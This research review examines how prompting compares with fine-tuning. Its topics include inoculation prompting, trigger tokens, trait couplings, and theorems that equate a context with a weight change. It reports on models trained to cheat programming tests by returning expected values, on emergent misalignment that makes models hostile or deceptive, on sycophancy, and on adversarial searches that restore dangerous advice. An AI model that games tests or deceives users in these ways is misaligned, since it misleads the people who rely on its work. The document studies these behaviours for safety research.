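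Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first demonstrated this with a harmless pair of traits. They rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both, even on unrelated requests. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model replied in English, though it still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

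The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment that three datasets otherwise caused. One of these datasets contained only odd artistic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it without the prompt.

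In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in four other settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that cheat by returning the exact value a visible test expects. The inoculation prompt asked for code that works only on the given test. With two of the four prompts they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every solution in the training data was a cheat. It had apparently learned to follow the format and write proper Python while learning less of the cheating.

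Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the training data less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. For a single token, the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the data. The model computes p from a score called a logit, and the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is p − 1. Training therefore pushes the logit up with a strength of 1 − p:

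| | Probability of the target token | Loss (nats) | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the inoculation prompt | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| With the inoculation prompt | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In this example, the prompt reduces training's push toward Spanish to about a tenth of what it would be without the prompt. A request for Spanish makes Spanish words likely but has little effect on the probability of capital letters, so the model still learns to write in capitals.

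One can also explain this in terms of characters. Suppose a malicious assistant would write a certain piece of insecure code 50 percent of the time and a helpful one 1 percent of the time. A training example with that code then multiplies the odds of a malicious character by 50. But if the prompt orders the assistant to be malicious, an obedient helpful character might write the code as often as a malicious one, in which case the example would leave the odds unchanged. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the prompt may "explain away" the apparent malice in the data.

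Several results support the idea that a prompt must evoke a trait to protect against it. Tan and colleagues found that an irrelevant prompt did not reduce misalignment from insecure code, and neither did one that resembled a working prompt but left out the bad behavior. They also trained a model to write in Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob". When they then used that sentence for inoculation, it worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A matching sentence about Alice, whom they had associated with capital letters, had a weaker effect, for reasons they could not explain. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the trait before training and how well it protected against the trait afterward. The correlations between the two measures were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in the four cases where the comparison worked.

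In the fifth case, none of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, yet they still protected it against learning to cheat. Wichers and colleagues think this untuned base model did not follow the instructions. That explains why the prompts failed to elicit cheating, but not why they protected the model, since a prompt that doesn't make cheating more likely should not reduce how much training teaches the model to cheat.

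Inoculation is good evidence that a prompt can replace some training, but weaker evidence that the two work by the same mechanism. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so anything that raises the target's probability will reduce how strongly training pushes the model to change. Wichers and colleagues note that other researchers got a similar benefit by steering a model toward the unwanted trait during training, without prompting for it.

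### Where the trait goes

Inoculation doesn't keep the trait out of the model entirely. Tan and colleagues found that they could bring misalignment back fairly easily with system prompts, including an innocuous one about writing code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, one of them benign. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

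A benign prompt can bring the trait back after inoculation, which suggests that training ties the trait to prompts like the one in the training data, as well as reducing how much the model learns. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Africa and Holmes wanted an inoculation prompt that users could not type, so they added a new token to the model's vocabulary. They froze the model's own weights and trained the token on about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the bad trait and one without. They then used the token alone as the system prompt while fine-tuning the model on bad advice, and removed the token before deployment.

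Before training, the token barely elicited the trait. On Qwen3.6-27B, it multiplied the odds of a reckless answer relative to a safe one by between 2 and 5 (0.6 to 1.6 nats), and on Gemma-4-31B it had no effect. An English sentence such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" multiplied the odds by at least 55 (4 to 14 nats). On a third model, OLMo, any one-word system prompt had about the same effect as the token. Yet the token gave about as much protection as the English sentence, when under the surprise explanation it should have given little. The table shows how dangerous the models' extreme sports advice was after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over several kinds of system prompt that did not ask for danger.

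| Label on the bad examples during training | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 |
| English sentence | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 |
| English sentence, plus clean examples | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.210 |
| Untrained new token, plus clean examples | 0.122 | 0.146 | 0.287 |
| Trained new token, plus clean examples | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.216 |

The clean examples probably explain much of this. They made up half of the training data and paired safe answers with neutral, unrelated or opposite system prompts. Reckless answers therefore followed the token and safe answers appeared everywhere else, so a model could learn to use the token as a signal whatever it meant at the start. This would explain why even an untrained token did well, particularly on Qwen. It would also explain why irrelevant prompts failed for Tan and colleagues, who used the same prompt for every bad example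 and included no clean examples for contrast. Training with the new token and no clean examples would test this.

Measurements after fine-tuning also suggest that the models learned to treat the token as a signal. Restoring the token raised the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by 32 to 72 nats, far more than it did before training. With no prompt, the fine-tuned models favored reckless answers 12 to 75 nats less than the original models did. Training had therefore taught the models to be reckless after the token and more careful without it, rather than simply changing them less. Africa and Holmes also found that making the English sentence a much stronger trigger, by training it on the same pairs of answers, did not noticeably improve its protection. The danger scores may already have been close to the lowest these models could reach.

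The change is also visible in the activations. Africa and Holmes compared the model's state after the token with its states after about 1,040 prompts that a person could type. They divided the distance from the token's state to the nearest typed prompt's state by the typical distance between neighboring typed prompts. With fine-tuning, this ratio rose from 3.5 to 7.9 on Qwen, from 0.8 to 2.7 on Gemma, and from 1.3 to 22.4 on OLMo. On Gemma and OLMo, the token's state was originally about as close to a typed prompt's state as typed prompts were to each other, and fine-tuning moved it farther away.

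This makes the trait hard for users to trigger. After inoculation with the English sentence and the same clean examples, Qwen gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27.9 percent of the time when a user typed that sentence or a close variant. After inoculation with the token, the rate was 0.1 percent. But an automated search for adversarial prompts, which used the models' weights, restored much of the dangerous advice on Gemma and some of it on OLMo. The token also hardly helped against sycophancy. On Qwen, it reduced agreement with users' wrong answers only from 29.8 to 27.4 percent, while an English prompt reduced it to 17.7 percent.

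These findings complicate the idea that prompts and training are interchangeable. If a prompt supplied the same thing as the training data, the model would learn little from the data. In the token experiment, the model learned a great deal, and the prompt determined when it would use what it had learned. A prompt's effect therefore depends partly on the model's training, and it can change drastically while the prompt stays the same.

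### Traits that training has linked

Training can also give an ordinary prompt a side effect that its wording doesn't suggest. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, mixed with ordinary web text.

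With the documents alone, the model never showed the character's second trait when asked about its favorite tree, its ultimate goal or trouble with a friend. The researchers then brought out only the first trait in three ways and checked whether the second appeared too. They prompted the model, for example with "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing", fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed the first trait, and steered it by adding a vector for that trait to its activations. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the second trait.

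| How the first trait was brought out | Acaciawl: acacias | Quanquer: conquest | Ducky: against friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, average of three wordings | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| Steering, best setting | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Any of the three, without the documents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the first trait produced the second in 49 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the character. The rates can't be compared fairly across methods, because each steering figure is the best of many settings, measured on only ten answers, and the results of prompting varied a lot with the wording. One sentence about quantum mechanics led to talk of conquest in 62 percent of answers, while another did so in 21 percent.

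The link was fairly specific. Fine-tuning the Quanquer model to love chemistry brought out the wish for conquest in 10 percent of answers, while fine-tuning it to love artificial intelligence brought it out in none. Links could also form a chain. When a second set of documents connected discouraging friendships with giving whisky to classmates, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky 64 percent of the time, though no document mentioned both that style and whisky.

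Of the experiments that combine prompts with training, this one best fits a shared mechanism. Marks and colleagues' account predicts the result, and Hahm and colleagues drew on that account in designing the test. If a prompt and fine-tuning both make a character more probable, both should also bring out the character's other traits. At the least, the results show that prompting, fine-tuning and steering can all draw on the same association in the weights, though they may do so in different ways. Hahm and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for the steering result, that the vectors for the two traits overlap. After they removed the overlap, steering toward the first trait still produced the second in up to 60 to 80 percent of answers.

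For in-context alignment, the finding means that a short statement of values could elicit a set of good dispositions that training had linked to it. But a harmless instruction could equally elicit a harmful trait, and a developer who read only the prompt would have no warning.

Fine-tuning in the opposite direction gave less consistent results. Training on a love of acacias brought out the love of owls in every answer, and training on conquest brought out quantum mechanics in 97 percent. But training the Ducky model to discourage friendships never produced the rubber-duck style. Hahm and colleagues point out that the training answers were in ordinary prose, so the model was trained on a thousand examples of a jealous companion that did not talk like a duck. A short prompt telling the model to discourage friendships would not have included those examples, but they tested prompts only in the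 original direction.

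## The mathematics of replacing a context with a weight change

Prompts and training sometimes substitute for each other and sometimes interfere, and behavioral tests have not shown why. A theorem from 2025 shows that, for any context and any token, some change to the model's weights has exactly the same effect as the context. The theorem gives a separate weight change for each token, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all of them, so it doesn't prove that prompting is a kind of fine-tuning. Researchers have since looked for a single change that works for every token, but in ordinary language models they have found only approximations.

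### Where the context enters

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every block revises that vector. A block consists mainly of an attention layer, which averages vectors from different positions, followed by a feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector called a bias, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

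Only attention moves information from one position to another. When a model processes a word in the middle of a conversation, the feed-forward layer receives one vector, the one for that word, so the system prompt can affect the layer's output only if attention has already changed that vector.

Let a be the attention output for some token when the model sees the rest of the conversation but not the context in question. Adding the context changes the output by d, to a + d. Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google, who proved the theorem in *Learning without training*, call d the context vector. They note that the model never computes d itself. A normal run produces only a + d, so finding d takes a second run without the context.

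### The theorem for one token

With the context, the feed-forward layer begins by computing W(a + d). Without it, the layer computes Wa. The goal is to find a matrix M that makes up the difference when added to W:

(W + M)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

Ma = Wd

so M has to turn the vector a into the vector Wd. This matrix does so:

M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a| is the length of a. Each entry of the matrix (Wd)aᵀ is an entry of Wd times an entry of a. Multiplying M by a gives Wd times aᵀa/|a|². Since aᵀa is the squared length of a, the fraction equals 1 and the result is Wd. The rest of the feed-forward layer then receives the same numbers as it would with the context, so it produces the same output. The proof requires only that a is not zero.

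M has rank one because all its columns are multiples of a single vector, Wd. Many other matrices would also work, because if a has 1,000 entries, each row of the matrix has 1,000 unknowns and only one equation to satisfy. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and prove that it is unique. This solution has no effect on vectors at right angles to a.

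Real blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention layer's result past the feed-forward layer and adds it to the output. The context changes this result too, and adding d to the feed-forward layer's final bias corrects for it. Once the first block gives the output it would have given with the context, the second block receives the right input and can be corrected in the same way, and so on up the stack. In a ten-layer transformer trained to continue simple numerical patterns, the outputs of the corrected blocks differed from those of the original blocks by about one part in a million.

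Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to every position in the text and to the way most transformers normalize their vectors. Each position has its own weight change. They tested this for only one step of generation, on small transformers that had learned a similar numerical task.

### Three tokens and one matrix

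A small example shows why the change depends on the token. Suppose that vectors have two entries and that W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, so that Wd is just d. For the token "red", let a = (1, 0) and d = (0.5, 1). Listing the rows in order, the formula gives

M₁ = [[0.5, 0], [1, 0]]

Adding M₁ to W turns (1, 0) into (1.5, 1), which is a + d, as required.

Now suppose that the token "blue" has a = (0, 1) and needs the shift d = (−0.5, 0). M₁ does nothing to it, because the second column of M₁ is zero. A different matrix serves both tokens:

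M₂ = [[0.5, −0.5], [1, 0]]

Finally, let the token "purple" have a = (1, 1) and need the shift (1, 1).

| Token | a | Shift needed | Shift from M₁ | Shift from M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| blue | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| purple | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |

M₂ gives "purple" the wrong shift, and no other matrix gives all three tokens the right one. The vector for "purple" is the sum of the vectors for "red" and "blue", so any fixed matrix that shifts those two correctly will shift "purple" by the sum of their shifts, which is (0, 1).

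One matrix can replace a context exactly for every token only if d is always the same linear function of a. We have no reason to expect this of ordinary attention. For instance, a prompt that asks for pirate talk should make a large difference at the start of an answer and almost none halfway through a telephone number. Dherin and colleagues also conclude that, for transformers in general, no single fixed change can represent a context exactly.

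The example also shows that a fixed change can be exact for the tokens used to calculate it and wrong for the next one. M₂ was exact for "red" and "blue". In a real model, whose vectors have thousands of entries, one matrix could be exact for thousands of tokens, as long as none of their vectors was a linear combination of the others. Someone who tested the matrix only on those tokens would think it fully reproduced the prompt's effect.

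### The theorem in current models

The original proof used the bias at the end of the feed-forward layer, which models such as Gemma and Llama do not have. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) proved that other weights can take its place. The new proof requires that a block's weights can be adjusted to imitate any change in the feed-forward layer's input, and that they can be adjusted to add any desired vector to the block's output.

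Gemma's feed-forward layer starts with two matrices instead of one, and each gets a rank-one change. The layer has no output bias, but the model multiplies each entry of the output by a trained scale factor, and adjusting those factors replaces the missing bias. If an entry is 0.5 before scaling and the context would have added 0.2 to the total, raising the scale factor by 0.4 supplies the 0.2. In Llama and Falcon, a rank-one change to the layer's last matrix has the same effect. The proof also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The researchers found a design for which no exact change is possible, but they know of no model in use that has it.

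They tested the result by asking the billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the forecast, they ran the original model with the prompt and recorded each block's output. They then calculated new weights to reproduce those outputs and ran the altered model with no context. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model chose the same token as the original every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it agreed on 87.5 percent of tokens, because finding the new scale factors can involve dividing by numbers close to zero. A version of the calculation that mostly avoids such divisions raised agreement to 100 percent.

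This confirms the algebra in a real language model, but the procedure differs from fine-tuning in two ways. The new weights have to absorb the text generated so far as well as the prompt, so the weights for the tenth token differ from those for the ninth. The procedure also begins by running the original model with the prompt, so it can only reproduce an effect already recorded, not predict what a prompt will do.

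The calculated weight change does not show where in the network the context acts. In theory, Goldwaser and colleagues could have put the context's whole effect into the last block and left the others unchanged, although rounding errors make this impractical. They spread the change over all the blocks to keep each part small.

### When one change is exact

For one kind of transformer, a single change does replace a context for every later token. In ordinary attention, the current token has a query vector q, and each position j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The attention that position j receives is proportional to the exponential of q·kⱼ, which measures how well the query and key match. Linear attention uses the match itself, without the exponential, and in its simplest form the output is

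Σ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The sum in parentheses on the right doesn't involve q, so the part that comes from the context is a fixed matrix. A developer can calculate it once, store it in the model and use it for any later token. This isn't possible in ordinary attention, because q can't be separated from the keys inside the exponential.

Chen, Hu and colleagues used this fact to convert prompts into permanent additions to a model (*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, 2024). They gave a 12-layer model sequences in which certain letters each had a partner that always followed them, and the partners changed from one sequence to the next. The model predicted the partner with 99.95 percent accuracy when the earlier text was in its context and 2.23 percent when it was not. After they converted the text into stored matrices, the model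 again scored 99.95 percent with no context.

The model needed a new term to hold these matrices, because the existing attention weights could not hold them in general. Those weights only multiply the input, so they contribute nothing when the input is all zeros, but the context's matrix remains.

Chen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the conversion on GPT-2, an older language model with ordinary attention. Without the prompt, the model's scores for the next token differed from the prompted scores by 16.56 percent on average. Conversion reduced the difference to 9.17 percent. In one example, the prompt said that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. Given only the words "He is the CEO of", the converted model continued with Microsoft and the original model with a cryptocurrency exchange.

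Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this work because it shows that feed-forward weights can absorb a context exactly even where attention weights cannot. But the theorem provides a separate weight change for each token, rather than the single change for all later inputs that Chen and colleagues wanted.

### Approximating a prompt with a fixed patch

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the fixed change that comes closest to the exact ones. They ran a model on a few sample texts with and without an instruction and recorded a and d for each token. They then chose the matrix with the smallest total squared error, Σ |Maᵢ − Wdᵢ|², which is

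M = (Σ Wdᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For "red", "blue" and "purple", this gives approximately [[0.83, −0.17], [1, 0]]. Each token's shift is off by one third in the first entry and correct in the second, so the error is the same size for all three tokens instead of being large for "purple".

The patch also includes a fixed vector, the average of the dᵢ, to correct the skip connection. Researchers who steer models often make their steering vectors similarly, by averaging the difference between activations under two prompts. Mazzawi and colleagues take their result as a mathematical justification for this practice, because the average is the fixed vector with the smallest squared error.

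The patches were tested on Gemma 3 1B. The table compares the original model with an instruction in its context to the patched model without the instruction.

| Task | Measure | With the instruction | Patched, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | Exact answer | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | Similarity in meaning | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word | Similarity in meaning | 98.4% | 95.0% |
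| Name a country's capital | Exact answer | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a word in an invented 32-entry dictionary | Exact answer | 100% | 91% |

The patch for arithmetic needed only ten examples, though its score is the best of ten steps, each tested on 20 new problems. The translation scores may overstate how well the patch works compared with the score for capitals, because another language model graded each translation on how close it was in meaning. A nearly right word could get most of the credit, while a wrong capital got none.

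In a test closer to alignment, the instruction asked the model to rewrite a toxic sentence politely without changing its meaning. An automatic detector rated 90.5 percent of the original sentences as toxic, compared with 6.7 percent of the prompted model's rewrites and 6.2 percent of the patched model's. The patch worked as well as the prompt at reducing toxicity, but the patched model's rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference answers, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1 for the prompted model. The patched model may have made sentences less toxic by dropping parts of them more often.

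The invented dictionary shows most clearly how narrow a patch can be. The patched model answered 91 percent of questions correctly when their wording matched the samples used to compute the patch, but only 42.7 percent when Mazzawi and colleagues reworded them, for instance by asking what was stored under a word instead of what the word's value was. Even with only eight entries, accuracy fell from 99 to 79.1 percent. They attribute these drops to overfitting, which the formula may explain. The inverse exists only if the sample vectors cover every direction, and a few short samples probably contain too few tokens for that. The data don't constrain the patch in the directions the samples miss.

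### A test on twelve benchmarks

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, independently tested these patches on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a movie review is positive, using solved examples as the context. They compared the patches with their own method, which fits a matrix and a constant vector to each attention layer instead of each feed-forward layer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

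| Model | No examples | Examples in context | Mazzawi and colleagues' patch | Woo and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 78.6 | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 82.2 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

On the two smaller models, the feed-forward patch was worse than no patch. For Llama, this was due to a single set of science questions, on which accuracy fell from 87.0 to 45.7 percent. On the other 11 tasks, the patched model averaged 73.1 percent, slightly above the 72.2 percent of the model with no examples but still far from reproducing the effect of the context.

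Woo and colleagues' own patch did about as well as the examples, or better. Llama scored 72.8 percent with only the patch's constant vector, which shifts every token equally, and 80.6 percent with only its matrix, which shifts each token according to that token's vector. In the toy example, the best constant shift for "red", "blue" and "purple" has a total squared error of 1.83, while the best matrix has an error of 0.33. In both cases, most of the context's effect depends on the token it acts on.

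A patched model that scores higher than the prompted model is still an inexact replacement for it, like the distilled students that outscored their teachers. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, examples in the context lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.9 to 50.7 percent. An exact replacement for the context would also have lowered it, but the patched model scored 68.7 percent. Overall, the patch followed the context's effects fairly well. In each of five models, the patch tended to help most on the tasks where the examples helped most, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.998.

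### What the theorem implies about trained values

The theorem does not show that prompting and training share a mechanism. It makes a context equivalent to a weight change, and training also changes weights, but the two changes may differ. A prompt that states some values therefore doesn't necessarily do what training on those values does.

The main difficulty is that the theorem holds for any weights and any prompt. Dherin and colleagues point out that it applies even to a model with its initial random weights. Such a model can't follow instructions, yet every context still has an exactly equivalent weight change. The algebra requires only that a is not zero, because some matrix can always turn a nonzero vector into any other vector.

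The theorem also holds for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. These networks generally learn less well from context than transformers do, so the existence of an equivalent weight change cannot be what makes a model good at learning from context. In one comparison, Dherin and colleagues found that as the context grew longer, the equivalent change settled down in a network with attention but kept fluctuating in a recurrent one. This may help explain the difference between the two designs, but it is an experimental result and does not follow from the theorem.

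A result that would be true whether or not prompting and training share a mechanism is not evidence about whether they do. Even the success of context distillation is better evidence, because distillation could have failed.

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the model never makes it. Goldwaser and colleagues add that even if a context can be compressed into weights, this does not show that a transformer runs a learning procedure that does this. The weight changes for successive tokens of context can be written as steps of gradient descent, the method developers use to train models, but Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way.

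Training on values matters mostly for situations that the training data did not include, and the theorem does not show how a model would behave in them. Suppose a prompt tells a model to admit when it is unsure, and a user asks about an old election. The theorem gives a weight change that reproduces the model's next token in that answer. To learn how the model would handle a question about a drug dose, one has to run it on that question with the prompt and calculate another weight change, which only reproduces the result of the prompted model applying the principle to the new case.

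M₁ and M₂ have exactly the same effect on "red" but different effects on "blue". If "red" were a request that the prompt covered and "blue" one that it did not, either matrix would satisfy the theorem. Fine-tuning likewise produces one of many weight changes that fit its data. The data, the loss and the training procedure determine which one, and therefore how the trained values carry over to new requests.

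The theorem rules out one objection to moving values from a prompt into the weights: that a context can change a single prediction in a way no weight change could. It leaves open whether one weight change can match the context's effect on every prediction at once. It also doesn't show that a context can reproduce the effect of every weight change, so it does not affect Petrov and colleagues' limits on what a prefix can make a model do.

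Fixed patches are more informative because, like fine-tuned weights, they have to work on inputs that weren't used to compute them. Unlike context distillation, they also aim to reproduce the context's effect inside each layer. A patch that worked on a wide range of new inputs would show that a fixed set of weights can reproduce that effect. Results so far are mixed and come from narrow tasks.

A prompt that states values is probably harder to replace with a fixed patch than an instruction to add numbers. Every input in the arithmetic test called for the same operation, whereas a prompt about avoiding harm should change the response a lot when a user asks for a poison and very little when the user asks for a recipe. The detoxification test did not require this distinction either, because every input was a toxic sentence and every correct response was a polite version of it. Nobody has reported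 testing a fixed patch for a general statement of values on both kinds of request.

Training might still succeed where such a patch failed. Mazzawi and colleagues calculated their patches from ten or fewer examples for most tasks, and solved for one layer's change at a time. Context distillation uses far more text and adjusts the weights until the final outputs match those of the prompted model. It has reproduced the effects of many prompts more closely than these patches have.

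The context vector d could add an internal measurement to a comparison between principles given in context and the same principles given as training documents. For requests unlike anything in the documents, researchers could record d at each layer of the prompted model and compare it with how training shifted the same activations in the trained model. Similar shifts would be evidence of a shared mechanism, because the algebra does not guarantee them.

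## Whether models generalize alike from context and from fine-tuning

Dherin and colleagues' theorem gives a weight change that reproduces a context's effect on one token, but it can't predict what a model would learn from training on the same text. An older proposal is that a transformer reading examples in its context carries out gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train it. If so, a model might learn the same things from examples in its context as from training on them. The proposal is correct for some small networks trained on simple problems. For ordinary language models the evidence is weak, and when researchers give a model the same material both ways, it often generalizes differently.

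### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

At each step of gradient descent, the training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can make the same prediction that a model would make after one such step.

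Suppose the context contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, and a simple model predicts the answer to x as Wx. Its loss is half the average squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ |Wxᵢ − yᵢ|²

If W starts at zero, one step with learning rate η changes it to

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so the prediction for a new input x is (η/N) Σ (xᵢ·x) yᵢ. Linear attention outputs Σ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ. If the query q is the new input, each key is an example's input, and each value is the example's answer times η/N, the two formulas are identical.

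For instance, suppose the context pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the new input is 3. With η = 0.2, one step of gradient descent raises W from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4), which is also 3. Both predictions are halfway from zero to the right answer, 6.

To see whether training produces such weights, the researchers trained a single layer on a stream of these problems, each with a different hidden rule. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had derived by hand. The layer also had the same loss as gradient descent on inputs larger than any in its training, where both did badly. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

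The result assumes that attention is linear, that each token contains both an input and its answer, and that the network was trained only on regression problems. The second assumption is the easiest to relax, because an earlier layer can learn to copy each answer next to its input. The network matched gradient descent less closely with ordinary attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

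In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues independently proposed a similar account in which each step takes more layers. They found that larger networks behaved more like ordinary least squares, which calculates the best-fitting rule directly. Depth matters because, as *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves, a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent.

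All of this concerns a loss that the researchers fixed in advance, the squared error on the examples. It is much easier to find a gradient-descent form if one may choose the loss afterward. In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues write the effect of each new context token as a matrix Gᵢ added to the weights. For any Gᵢ, one can define the loss

Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h

where h is the learning rate. Its gradient is −Gᵢ/h, so a step of gradient descent adds exactly Gᵢ. In the same way, a temperature that rises by 3 degrees and then falls by 2 has taken two steps of gradient descent, each on a loss made up to fit. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the interest lies in what each Gᵢ measures, namely how much one more token changes the attention output. They also recover the squared-error result for linear attention with weights chosen by hand, which shows that a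 transformer can run gradient descent but not that any language model does.

### Tests on ordinary language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim that language models learn from context by "implicit finetuning." They gave two GPT models up to 32 labeled examples of a classification task in context, such as judging movie reviews. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, in the same order and for a single pass, changing only the weights that produce keys and values. Putting the examples in context corrected 86 to 89 percent of the wrong answers that fine-tuning had corrected.

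This overlap is weak evidence that the two methods work alike, because the models did so well with examples in context that they would have gotten many of those questions right anyway. On one set of movie reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5 percent with no examples, 73.9 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with examples in context. The overlap on that test was 91.8 percent, about the same as the in-context score. Across all six tasks, fine-tuning raised the average from 55 to 64 percent, and in-context examples raised it to 76 percent. Since the two methods affected accuracy so differently, they were probably not doing the same thing.

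The team also measured how each method changed the attention layers' outputs. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the method of calculation could inflate these scores. Dai and colleagues had scaled all the activations to the same length before subtracting, which leaves some of the original activation in both differences, so two unrelated random changes can score 0.25. Without the scaling, the smaller model and a network with random weights both averaged a similarity of 0.09 on five of the tasks. A network with random weights can't learn from context, so the trained model's equal score is no evidence about in-context learning. On a second measure, which compares changes in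 where the model attends, the trained model scored 0.22 and the random network 0.15.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads examples, each layer's activations depend only on earlier layers. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer according to the error in the final output, so the adjustment depends on later layers too. The researchers designed a version of gradient descent without this dependence, in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next word. Averaged over the six tasks, it raised the two similarity measures from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.27 to 0.34, although both fell on one task, sorting news articles by topic. A modified hypothesis might therefore fit better, but the scores are still low.

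In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two claims that earlier papers tended to conflate. The first is that some set of weights makes a transformer carry out gradient descent, and the second is that pre-training on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression experiments support only the first, and the researchers give several reasons to doubt the second.

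One objection is that, in a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would require over 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer small entries than that. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, and dense matrices can have a sparse product. The factor η/N is harder to explain, because it depends on the number of examples, while a model's weights stay the same however many examples it reads.

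The order of examples in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably, but order makes no difference to standard gradient descent, which averages the loss over all the examples. Practical training methods take examples in batches and do depend on order, so Shen and colleagues tested two of these as well. They found that LLaMA-7B was still much more sensitive to the order of examples in its context. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and the methods they tested.

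The researchers also compared the ten tokens the model ranked as most probable after learning from context and after fine-tuning. Rankings from two prompts with the same examples in a different order overlapped much more with each other than with a fine-tuned model's. But fine-tuned models saved at different points in training, or trained at different learning rates, also overlapped little with one another, so low overlap alone does not show that the two kinds of learning differ. The models had also trained for up to 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting. The researchers conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

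Even if language models did run gradient descent on their context, they might not learn the same things from it as they would from training. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the gradient descent steps improve a small linear model inside the network, while fine-tuning changes the weights of the whole network. A small linear model and a network with billions of weights can generalize very differently from the same data.

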